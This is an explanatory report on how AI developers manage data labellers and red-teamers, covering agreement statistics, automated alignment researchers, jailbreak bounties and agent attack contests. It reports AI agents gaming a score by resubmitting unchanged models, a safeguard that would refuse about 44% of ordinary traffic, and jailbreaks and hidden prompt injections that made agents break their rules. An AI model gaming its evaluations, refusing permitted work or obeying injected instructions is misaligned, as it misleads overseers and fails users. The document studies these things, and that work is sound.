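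Spending on contract work has grown over the same period, as Mercor's revenue shows. A Mercor speaker in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* says that around 2024 customers began to want teams of lawyers, doctors and bankers instead of low-skilled crowds. Mercor sells such teams, so it has an interest in this account, but the rater cuts and the growth in rubric work both fit it. People still do routine labelling. Ernest, a former online tutor in 科技迷M's article, plays recorded conversations at a tenth of their speed and marks to the millisecond when each speaker starts and stops.

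### A test of automated researchers

Researchers have also tried to automate the design of the training itself. Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents outperformed people on one research problem, how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner extended the idea in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* to ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, leaking private information, and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). The study appears on Anthropic's blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's narrower title is more accurate.

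The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. For each kind of misbehaviour, four agents surveyed the literature, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would choose a method, describe it in a short paper before seeing any results, and train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five public benchmarks, and the agent shared the result so the others could build on it. Another copy of Opus 4.8 read the code in advance and rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers.

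On each benchmark the score was the share of the remaining gap that the method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark, which penalises uneven progress. Closing 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another gives 30%, where an ordinary average would give 50%. If a model makes no progress on one of the benchmarks, the result is zero. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

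The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the kind of misbehaviour. In all ten cases, the leading method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 human researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten problems. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the ten problems. Each worked for up to eight hours at $150 an hour. Chen and colleagues implemented the proposals and scored them in the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven problems, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, so five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight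 hours. The agents' figure leaves out the cost of the chips used for training.

Anthropic cautions that the human researchers could not see their results and try again. It therefore treats the study less as a direct contest than as evidence for a division of labour, in which Claude finds promising methods and people refine them. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so they benefited from luck. Anthropic's chart for deception shows 85% for the agents and 20% for people, but this exaggerates the difference because the 20% is the average of six researchers' proposals. The accompanying text puts the agents' best method only 20% ahead of the best human one, so the best researcher must have closed well over half the gap in a single attempt.

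In 30 further runs, Chen and colleagues gave the agents a human proposal as a starting point. These runs did no better than 30 others in which the agents chose their own direction. The rules of the contest don't explain this result as easily.

They also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early checkpoint of the stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best solution closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. That solution used only about 2,400 training examples from simple templates and public datasets. Meta's Llama 2-Chat, an older open model, needed more than 1.4 million human comparisons. If such small synthetic datasets are enough, developers will need far fewer labellers for this kind of work. But the checkpoint had already received some alignment training, and the agent was optimising for the same automated audit that produced its final score. Nobody tested whether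 the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a better score by chance. None of the flagged methods became the reported method for any problem. The monitor was itself Opus 4.8, and Anthropic is only cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating.

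People had decided in advance what the agents should improve and which benchmarks would measure it. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much safety research lacks such a measure. On questions that are hard to judge, agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. A developer might then wrongly conclude that its next model was safe.

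### What developers still pay people to judge

Developers still buy professional judgement in fields that lack automatic tests. According to 茄子, Mercor maintains that human experts will remain irreplaceable in complex, high-stakes fields such as law. Mercor would be expected to argue this, and the HealthBench results support only a weaker claim. AI could write the criteria once it had a good answer, so experts may need to provide only a reliable answer, not a whole rubric.

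People also find faults that a model's designers would not think to look for. 科技迷M describes models that can pass advanced physics exams but tell a traveller to change trains between two lines that never meet. To catch that error, someone has to think of the question and know the railway. If a model fails a task in an RL environment every time, the task might be impossible, so a person may have to check by solving it without seeing the answer.

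Vendors forbid contractors to use AI because customers are paying for a human check. Training on AI-generated text can also degrade a model, which is known as model collapse. Developers do deliberately train on synthetic data, including successful attempts from RL environments, but they know where it came from and can keep only what passes a test. A contractor who secretly uses a chatbot removes that safeguard. One retail specialist did so after her time for each task fell from eight hours to three and a half. She asked ChatGPT and Copilot how to make her request harder for them, then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded human.

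Some work depends on the contractor being a person in an ordinary place. An aspiring screenwriter recorded himself asking a chatbot for a fitness plan while he rattled pots and pans in his kitchen. Katya's judgement of a chatbot's tone was useful because users would react to that tone too.

Expert tasks lose their value as models learn to do them. Halluminate's chief executive told Inc. Russia that environments need to become about twice as complex every six to eight months to keep improving the best models. In August his company tested seven leading models on 88 tasks based on real company acquisitions, which specialists in such deals had written and checked. The best model averaged 51%. In one task a contract's terms kept changing across 21 emails and four sets of minutes, and the models missed necessary edits or relied on outdated figures.

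## How does management affect the quality of contracted data?

In 2019 and 2020, OpenAI ran two projects that used human feedback to train a language model to summarise text. It managed the labellers very differently in the second project, so comparing the two gives a rough before-and-after test of how management affects data quality.

### Two attempts at the same task

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small early model, to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. They recruited labellers through Scale AI and sent the company short instructions and about 100 worked examples. A labeller read a text and four summaries of it, then picked the best summary. The largest training runs used 60,000 of these choices.

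The resulting model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Labellers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. They liked the model's summaries slightly less than those from a program that returned only the first three sentences of the source.

The researchers had told labellers to penalise false statements but had not mentioned copying. Copied sentences are usually true, so labellers tended to favour them. Ziegler and colleagues also suspected that some labellers saved time by checking for copied text instead of reading closely. OpenAI missed the problem partly because it was collecting labels while the model trained. Scale had to return judgements quickly, and by the time it identified a poor labeller, the reward model might already have learned from their choices.

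Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to the Reddit posts with a different process. They first compared many summaries themselves, then hired a few labellers to do the same and discussed disagreements with them. They wrote instructions for a larger group only after this. OpenAI recruited labellers through Upwork, a freelancing site, and two vendors, Scale and Lionbridge. It paid them by the hour, starting with a training period in which they were sometimes told immediately which summary the researchers had preferred and why. It kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. OpenAI sent out work in large batches, which left time to check it. Labellers could ask questions in a shared chat room, come to office hours, and occasionally discuss disputed cases on a video call.

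OpenAI improved these labellers' work without making them employees or moving them into its office. Many probably worked far away. Of about 20 who answered a survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino.

| Reddit summaries | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller's choice | Best of four | Better of two |
| Agreement expected from random picks | 25% | 50% |
| Labeller and researcher agree | 38% | 77% |
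| Two researchers agree | 61% | 73% |
| Two labellers agree | 46% | 72% |

The raw figures exaggerate the improvement because random picks agree more often when there are only two options. A simple correction measures how far agreement has moved from chance towards perfection:

corrected agreement = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

By this measure, agreement between labellers and researchers rose from 17% to 54%. Agreement between two researchers barely changed, from 48% to 46%, which suggests that the judgements had not become much easier. The 77% comes from a subset of comparisons that the researchers had labelled especially often. For all the training data, they estimated 73% agreement, or 46% after the correction, which is still a large improvement.

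In the first project, labellers agreed with each other more often than with the researchers. The margins of error are wide, but the result is consistent with the labellers sharing a different standard from the one OpenAI wanted.

Besides managing labellers differently, OpenAI used larger models in the second project (1.3 billion and 6.7 billion weights, compared with 774 million in the first), changed the training method and chose the posts more strictly. All of these changes may have contributed to the better summaries. Even after allowing for length, labellers preferred the larger model's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time, and this time the researchers largely shared their preferences. The agreement figures are better evidence about management, although OpenAI changed too many practices at once to tell which mattered most.

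### What an agreement rate can hide

Chance agreement is harder to calculate when raters use one answer much more than another. Suppose that two doctors mark a chatbot's answers as good or bad. They agree on 80% of the answers, and each calls 70% of them good. If they gave their verdicts at random in these proportions, both would say "good" 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and both would say "bad" 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 58%. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of inter-rater agreement, applies the same correction as before:

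κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

The doctors have covered about half the distance between chance and perfect agreement.

The same 80% agreement can be much less impressive when most items fall into one category. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Haiku, a small Anthropic model, judged whether 1.25 million comments on news sites were toxic. Its error rates imply about 80% agreement with the reference labels, but kappa was only 0.25. Only about 8% of the comments were toxic by those labels, and Haiku called 78% harmless, so chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement.

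When one label is very rare, raters can agree on nearly every item and still have a modest kappa. In *CompOrca* (2026), a language model checked the same training data five times for answers that did not do what the user had asked. Each pass flagged about 3% of the answers. Any two passes agreed on roughly 98% of answers, but Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, was 0.68. Only 1.28% of the answers were flagged in all five passes.

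Kappa can also be low when the work is fine, because a few disagreements can lower it sharply if raters accept almost everything. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), for which volunteers checked safety training data in 11 languages, therefore reports both numbers. Most of the disputed items had been labelled harmless, but some volunteers thought that a fictional or softened scenario still had a harmful purpose. Neither number can show whether the label was wrong or the volunteers had read the rules differently, so someone has to look at the disputed items.

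### When voting helps

A developer can reduce random mistakes by giving each item to several people and taking the majority verdict. If labellers are right 70% of the time and err independently, a majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

A majority vote of five people is right 84% of the time, but this improvement depends on their mistakes being independent. If an unclear guideline misleads people so that each is right only 30% of the time on some kind of item, voting lowers accuracy further, to 22% for a majority of three.

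OpenAI's summarisation projects provide an example of each. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers' own inconsistency may explain why this gain looks smaller than the theory predicts, since they agreed with each other only 73% of the time. If every comparison has a right answer and people err independently, each researcher was right about 84% of the time, while labellers were right about 82% of the time alone and 91% by majority. A majority verdict would then match a researcher's about 78% of the time, close to the observed 77%. The labellers' mistakes may therefore have been largely independent, although this rough calculation treats all comparisons as equally hard.

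In the earlier project, by contrast, the preference for copied text came from majority votes among three people. Adding voters who had the same instructions and took the same shortcut would have made that preference look more certain.

Voting also costs money. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison because they preferred more comparisons to more reliable ones. When they tried to clean the data, removing labels from the workers who agreed least with the researchers did not help, and removing labellers' low-confidence choices hurt the reward model. A reward model can average out much of the random error across many examples, but not a mistake that most labellers share.

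### How developers chose their labellers

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). In a four-part screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked several answers to the same request, wrote their own answers to delicate requests, and named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to spot offensive speech. The researchers wanted candidates to agree with them at least 75% of the time on the first two parts and to average six out of seven on the third, but treated these as soft cutoffs.

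The labellers who passed the screening test agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a second group from the same suppliers, who took no test, agreed 77.3% of the time. This does not show that screening failed, because the test selected people who noticed sensitive content and shared the researchers' judgement, and people who notice more may also find more to disagree about. Both groups preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor at about the same rate.

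Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether the reward model had merely learned the quirks of particular labellers. They divided the labellers into five groups, trained on four and predicted the choices of the fifth. The predictions were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labellers whose choices were in the training data. The learned preferences transferred well to new labellers, at least to those OpenAI had hired and instructed in the same way.

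While collecting training data, OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, but for most tasks in the final evaluation it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A conscientious labeller might therefore have given opposite verdicts on the same pair of answers under the two sets of instructions, and no screening test would have revealed a problem.

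Anthropic's researchers were much less strict. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes letting workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, in the hope that a large and varied dataset would be worth as much as a smaller, carefully checked one. The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge its responses well, so they spot-checked workers' writing instead of their choices. These workers agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time.

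A reward model could still learn from such data. When Anthropic trained one on the helpfulness comparisons alone, its scores predicted quite accurately how often workers would prefer one answer to another. But a model that accurately predicts workers' choices also reproduces their mistakes. The workers often chose answers with broken web links, although Anthropic had told them that lying isn't helpful.

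| Project | How the researchers chose labellers | Agreement on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 2020 | Paid training, with minimum speed and agreement | 73% with researchers across the training data |
| WebGPT, 2021 | Paid trial of a few hours, with manual checks | 74% with researchers |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Four-part screening test | 72.6% with each other |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | Spot checks of writing | About 63% with researchers |

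These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the tasks differ. Choosing between two summaries of one post is a narrower task than choosing between two replies in an open-ended conversation. Researchers also count ties differently. For *WebGPT* (2021), a model that searched the web before answering, OpenAI counted half an agreement when one rater was neutral and the other had a preference, while Stiennon and colleagues excluded neutral verdicts.

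A dataset with many labellers can also be less varied than it looks, because a few of them may produce much of the data. Five of WebGPT's 56 contractors supplied about half of its data, and at one stage in Anthropic's project, roughly 20 people supplied about 80%. When work is this concentrated, one person's habits can affect thousands of examples.

Meta bought much of its data for Llama 2-Chat through vendors. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that different vendors and labelling platforms led to markedly different model performance, so a developer has to check the data even when a vendor manages the labellers. Meta's results improved when it set aside millions of examples from other sources and used a much smaller set of its own, which it stopped collecting after 27,540 written answers. When researchers compared 180 of the labellers' answers with the model's, the model's were often just as good,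 so Meta moved more of its effort from writing answers to comparing them.

A smaller experiment also found a difference between vendors. *Learning to Predict Usage Options of Product Reviews with LLM-Generated Labels* (2024) trained the same small model to find the product uses mentioned in a review, using labels from two vendors, from experts, and from two OpenAI models. One vendor's labels produced a significantly better model than the other's, but both vendors' labels produced worse models than those from experts or the OpenAI models. The vendors' labels probably included too few uses, so the model learned to miss them.

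Meta also asked labellers how strongly they preferred an answer. On its safety test, the reward model matched 94% of the choices that labellers rated "significantly better", but only 55% of those where they considered the difference negligible or were unsure. The overall figure was about 65%. An average agreement rate therefore depends heavily on how many close comparisons a developer includes. Leaving these out to raise the average would be a mistake, because a better model has the most to learn from them.

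### How checks fail

A short screening test lets many weak candidates through. If a vendor requires eight correct answers out of ten, a labeller who is right 90% of the time has a 93% chance of passing, but one who is right 70% of the time still has a 38% chance. With 50 questions and a pass mark of 40, the weaker labeller's chance falls to 8%. But a WebGPT comparison took about ten minutes, so 50 of them would take more than eight hours. Researchers can get more from a short test by looking for one particular fault. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes a test in which 45 recruits judged ten arguments each. The researchers dismissed those who did badly, especially anyone who blindly agreed with the model.

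Screening is also a poor predictor of how people will work a month later, so vendors hide check items with known answers in ordinary work. For the 2019 summaries, Scale had a few trusted labellers judge many items and kept the ones that several of them agreed on. It then gave these items to freelancers, at a rate that depended on how reliable each person seemed, and removed the freelancers who did badly.

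An alert freelancer could have spotted the check items, because they came from the untrained model and looked less and less like the other summaries as training went on. Items on which trusted labellers agree are also likely to be easy, so they can expose someone who clicks at random but are less useful for testing judgement on close calls. And if the trusted labellers all overlook copying, a freelancer who penalises it will fail the check.

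A developer can add layers of review. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), a vendor's quality team reviewed each batch, then the researchers checked at least 10% of it and accepted the batch if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels they checked. They did not aim for 100%, partly because of the cost and partly because complete agreement might only mean that labellers had absorbed the researchers' biases. Reviewers who know about such a threshold also have a reason to guess what the researchers think.

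Poor guidelines often cause low agreement among workers. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes safety labels collected from 70 full-time workers, reports disputes about whether a wrong answer counted as harmful and how an assistant should discuss subjects such as gun control. The researchers traced the disputes to overly simple criteria, and agreement rose by about 15% after they changed the criteria. If they had instead dismissed the workers who disagreed, agreement might have risen while the bad criteria stayed in place.

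They could tell the difference because they talked with the vendor's team almost every day. Direct contact also helped Anthropic set fair pay. Workers in its Slack channel pointed out that one version of the model responded slowly, which reduced their hourly earnings, so Anthropic raised the rate. OpenAI used Slack in a similar way for *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). It also gave about 5% of tasks to ten labellers each to see where they disagreed.

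Contact with labellers takes up researchers' time and, like demanding complete agreement, may make judgements more consistent without making them more correct. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other about 95% of the time on summaries they had discussed, compared with 73% elsewhere. Stiennon and colleagues also worried that labellers' standards would drift as they gained experience, so most batches included comparisons between an early model's summaries and human-written ones. If labellers began to prefer one side more often, their standards had probably changed. The researchers found little sign of such drift.

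### Pay and time limits

Anthropic used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowd-work site that pays by the task, and Upwork, where it could pay by the hour. Mechanical Turk workers were much faster and supplied about 80% of the data, but Anthropic found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on Upwork. This difference fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, but it is weak evidence because the two sites attract different people.

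Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing but also reduces the reward for finishing, so vendors set time limits. If the vendor does not pay for overruns, a contractor earns less for finishing early and nothing extra for finishing late. Like someone on a fixed fee, she bears the risk that a task is harder than the manager expected, but she cannot profit from working quickly.

Under such a limit, contractors are also likely to skimp on what nobody sees, such as a second look at a doubtful criterion.

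### Working conditions in 2026

The most detailed public accounts of labeller management are several years old. OpenAI described InstructGPT's screening test and gave its labellers' ages, education and nationalities, but *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set their models' values, found no similar information for GPT-4 or later work. Journalists' interviews with contractors now fill some of the gap. They provide considerable information about working conditions but cannot measure the quality of the data.

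The work has also changed, making the older checks harder to use. A WebGPT comparison took ten minutes, while writing a request and its rubric can take hours. Sacra gives an average rate of roughly $85 an hour for Mercor's experts, so a task of three and a half hours costs about $300, and having five people do it would cost nearly $1,500. A majority vote also cannot combine five different rubrics, so the developer again has to rely on one reviewer to read them and decide.

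Almost all the workers Josh Dzieza interviewed for the feature 科技迷M published in Chinese said that as a project went on, managers demanded more, allowed less time and paid less. Katya, the former journalist, started her first Mercor project happily, but it paused after two days and a manager cancelled it a few days later. Her third was nearly identical, except that she also had to find requests the model failed at, in the same time and for $8 an hour less.

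Chris, a television writer who had lost regular work to ChatGPT, feared that Mercor would remove him for being slow. Colleagues who mentioned on Slack that a task had taken longer than the time limit were sometimes gone the next day. He began to switch off Insightful, the program that tracked his working time to the second, while he read instructions. If he still went over the limit, he switched it off again and finished the task unpaid.

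Bianet interviewed Victoria, a communications specialist who worked for an unnamed vendor. The client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and Victoria received no pay for tasks that ran over. The workforce tripled, and her paid hours fell from 20 a week to three in her last two weeks. Team leaders rarely answered questions about faulty tasks or changing guidelines, and some put "No DMs!" (no direct messages) on their profiles. OpenAI's labellers in 2020 also depended on online contact, but OpenAI held office hours for them.

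Better day-to-day management does not always bring job security. Deniz, a consultant for the Russian technology company Yandex, had a long and good relationship with his team leaders. After two years, he and the rest of his team of 30 learned by email that their project was over.

The effects on these workers come from their own accounts. The effects on the data are inferences, although plausible ones.

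| Management practice | What workers described | Possible effect on the data |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter limits, with removal for slow work | Chris worked unpaid to appear fast enough | Recorded times look too short, so managers may set even tighter limits |
| Many more people on a project | Victoria spent hours waiting for tasks that others took within seconds | More of the work comes from people who are still learning the guideline |
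| Little contact with team leaders | Questions about faulty tasks went unanswered | Workers settle unclear points in different ways, or share the same wrong guess |
| Cancellation without notice | Katya and Deniz lost expected income | The next project starts without people who had learned the work |

Experience seems to matter. Anthropic thought the quality of its workers had probably improved over the project, and Stiennon and colleagues kept good labellers for as long as they could. But some careless comparisons can do little harm to a reward model trained on many, while a carelessly written rubric does more.

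People with complaints may also be more willing to talk to a journalist, and Bianet notes that some contractors thrive on the flexible, well-paid work. Vendors defend their monitoring as necessary. But some complaints have also led to legal claims. Bianet reports that Scale agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time, intrusive monitoring and the misclassification of workers as contractors. Surge faces a class action alleging wage theft. The settlement does not establish that the claims against Scale were true, and neither case concerns the quality of the data.

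### Labellers who ask a chatbot

Contractors' use of AI became a measurable problem soon after ChatGPT appeared. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts and estimated that 33% to 46% had used a language model. The estimate comes from inexpensive crowd work and is a poor guide to what specialists do today. Staff at data vendors told Dzieza that filtering out AI-generated material is a constant battle, which suggests the problem persists.

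The harm depends on what the contractor asks the chatbot to do. Correcting grammar may be harmless, but letting it make the judgement is not. A chatbot's judgements can differ considerably from the reference labels. When Haiku labelled news comments, it caught about 65% of those with a toxic reference label, but only about a fifth of all the comments it flagged had that label. Newer or larger models may do better, and the reference labels also contain mistakes.

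Labellers' use of chatbots also undermines checks based on agreement. If many labellers consult the same model, they make the same mistakes, so agreement may rise while the work gets worse, and a majority vote will confirm the error. In *CompOrca*, a second model supported only 19.5% of a sample of the flags that the first model had raised in all five passes. The models disagreed mainly about answers saying that a text did not contain the requested information. The second model usually counted these answers as doing what the user had asked. The rule could be read in two ways, and repeating the first model's judgement could not reveal this.

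Monitoring software does not reliably solve the problem either. The retail specialist who had chatbots help with her requests simply switched off Insightful first.

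## Which red-teaming can outsiders do?

A developer can pay strangers to make a model misbehave without having to trust them, because anyone with access to the same model can repeat a successful attempt. A labeller's mistake, by contrast, can go unnoticed for months. Failed attempts are harder to interpret, because the model's safeguards may be strong or the red-teamers may have lacked the skill, the time or the right version of the model.

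Much of this work consists of searching for jailbreaks, or ways to get a model to answer requests that its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works on most or all of the forbidden questions in a field, such as chemical weapons. Five groups of people search for jailbreaks.

| Red-teamers | Recruitment | Usual access | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | Open websites | A chat window | By the task or the hour |
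| Recruited specialists | Invitation, for knowledge of a field, language or region | Often a version from before release | A fee from the developer |
| Bounty hunters and contestants | Application or open sign-up | A chat window, sometimes with a description of the safeguards | Prizes for successful attacks |
| Government institutes | Their own staff | Models and safeguards, by agreement with the developer | Public salaries |
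| Testers inside the company | Employees, and occasionally a visiting outsider | Unfinished models, versions without safeguards, internal systems | Mostly salaries |

Most outside red-teamers could work from anywhere, since they use the model on a computer. They differ mainly in what they know and in how much the developer lets them see.

### Crowd workers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how 324 American crowd workers attacked Anthropic's early chatbots. All but 17 came from Mechanical Turk. Each worker chose a topic, chatted with the model for a few turns and tried to make it say something harmful. At every turn the worker saw two replies and picked the worse one, which doubled the chances of catching a bad reply and gave Anthropic comparisons for training a reward model.

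The workers made 38,961 attempts and considered about 35% of them successful. They were paid at least $60,000, or roughly $1.50 per attempt. About 50 people made 80% of the attempts, and some were much better at it than others. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, however good the attacks were, and some simply reused one request with a word or two changed. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory that workers tend to neglect quality when they are paid only for quantity.

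Attacks are easy to repeat, but someone still has to decide whether the answers are harmful, and reviewers often disagreed about which attacks had succeeded. Three reviewers rated each of 1,000 conversations on a five-point scale, and agreement among them and the original worker was only 0.32 (Fleiss' kappa). It rose to 0.49 when Ganguli and colleagues reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the original worker.

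Some red-teaming may take expertise. Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether their crowdworkers understood enough chemistry to judge a recipe for an illegal drug. None of the workers tried to get the model to write malicious code, although its training data included Python. A few Anthropic staff who knew the model well also tested it informally, and they found a type of attack that was missing from the crowd's dataset of nearly 39,000 attempts.

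### Recruited specialists

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a programme that began in 2022 with DALL-E 2, an image generator. OpenAI's employees first decide which risks need testing, because they see the early results and know what the new model should be able to do. They then recruit people who know those subjects, and the recruits often change the plan. For GPT-4, the priorities included natural science and cybersecurity. For DALL-E 3, a later image generator, experience of misinformation and bias mattered more.

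Outside experts bring knowledge that a developer's staff may not have, such as the politics of a particular region. They also notice faults that nobody has thought to test for. Testers of GPT-4o's speech found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice, and OpenAI then built a safeguard against this and an automatic test for it. The testers' varied voices and accents also helped OpenAI check how well the model worked for different speakers.

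Outsiders also have no stake in the launch, although those the developer chooses and pays are not fully independent. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that early access can give red-teamers an advantage in their own research or business. The paper's evidence for the programme consists of examples chosen by the company that runs it, so it cannot show how often outsiders find something that employees would have missed.

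What specialists find also depends on when they test. A version without safeguards can reveal dangerous abilities early, but it is harder to use than the finished model and may not show all of the finished model's abilities. A later version has some of the safeguards, but OpenAI may change them before release and make the findings obsolete. The public is already using the product by the time it has all its protections, including the monitoring that detects abuse.

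### Bounties and contests

A developer that doesn't know whom to recruit can offer a prize. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a safeguard in which separate models watch a conversation and block forbidden content. Anthropic ran the test through HackerOne, a platform where companies pay for reports of security flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a successful report earned up to $15,000. Anthropic told them how the safeguard was built and usually allowed one retry after feedback.

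The participants worked an estimated 4,720 hours, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 3,200 to 7,400. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Anthropic paid $95,000, including almost $3,000 for filling in surveys. The rest works out at about $20 an hour, the same as Anthropic had paid crowd workers on Upwork in 2022. But a bounty hunter who found nothing earned only $50 for each survey.

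The best reports were less impressive than their scores. A language model graded the answers against rubrics, and participants mostly found ways to satisfy the rubrics. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, while others got answers so long that they met many criteria through length alone. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the grading was the weakest part of the system. Participants could also be paid for answers with half the full detail, so they had little reason to look for anything worse.

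One report appeared to describe a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's investigation found that the safeguard had detected the harmful answer, but a software error had let a little more text through before the model stopped. An outsider with only a chat window could not have distinguished this error from a weak safeguard.

The safeguard would also have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, so the bounty showed that a strong defence was possible but not that Anthropic could sell a product with it.

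Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, objected to the goal of a single universal jailbreak because he thought an attack that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. Nine reports got substantive answers to more than six questions at the half-detail level. Sharma and colleagues argue that a person without scientific training needs reliable help at every stage of making a weapon. If each of ten steps independently had a 60% chance of yielding a detailed answer, all ten would do so only 0.6% of the time. This supports their choice of goal, but the assumptions favour the safeguard, since the steps may not be independent and someone stuck on one can look for the answer elsewhere.

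#### Five quiet days

In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with something close to it. The four shared $55,000.

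If the demonstration had ended after five days, Anthropic would have had a second clean result. But the participants' later success does not prove that open contests work better than selected groups. An automatic grader gave participants quick feedback, and Anthropic announced the cash prizes only on the third day. The guarded system was also probably different from the one in the bounty.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used further bounties to compare successive safeguards. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of a full answer. Red-teamers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries to the older type of safeguard and two in 226,000 queries to a new one. The rate fell by more than half, but at the old rate 226,000 queries would have produced only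 about four vulnerabilities, so the difference could easily be luck.

Bounty participants then made 569,000 queries to a version that took less compute to run, and found no universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. Experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that version, with considerable effort and automated tools. Red-teamers found no such jailbreak for the final version in more than 1,700 hours of testing.

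A simple formula suggests how much comfort to take from that. Suppose that a jailbreak exists and would take an average of H hours to find. If every hour has the same chance of success, the probability that T hours of work will miss it is

P(miss) = e^(−T/H)

If a jailbreak takes 1,000 hours to find on average, 1,700 hours of searching would miss it 18% of the time. The real risk may be higher, because the formula assumes every hour is equally likely to find it. The cheaper version withstood the bounty hunters but not the experts, and the same bounty hunters might not have broken it even with more time.

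#### A contest between models

The largest of these exercises tested AI agents, models that can act through tools such as email or a shopping account. The company Gray Swan ran it for a month in spring 2025, with sponsors that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants attempted 1.8 million attacks on 22 models from eight developers. They competed for $171,800 in prizes.

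Each model worked in simulated jobs with rules it must not break. In one, an assistant with access to medical records had to keep patients from seeing each other's files. More than 62,000 attempts to make a model break its rules succeeded, about one in 29, for less than $3 in prize money each. Every model did so repeatedly. Attacks hidden in material the model had to read succeeded in 27% of sessions, compared with 6% for attacks made directly in conversation.

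Such a contest can compare rival models, including some not yet released, which a single developer's employees could rarely do. This one showed that attacks on one model often worked on others, including models outside the contest, and that more capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Software judged each attempt first, and AISI's experts settled appeals.

The contest is a less reliable guide to how often agents would fail in ordinary use. Part of the prize money rewarded the number of successes, which encouraged contestants to repeat whatever worked. The ranking of models is also flawed because OpenAI's o3 was added late, after contestants had practised on the others.

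### Government institutes and insiders

AISI's own specialists also test developers' safeguards. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that they needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's protections against malicious hacking requests. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including longer tasks for agents.

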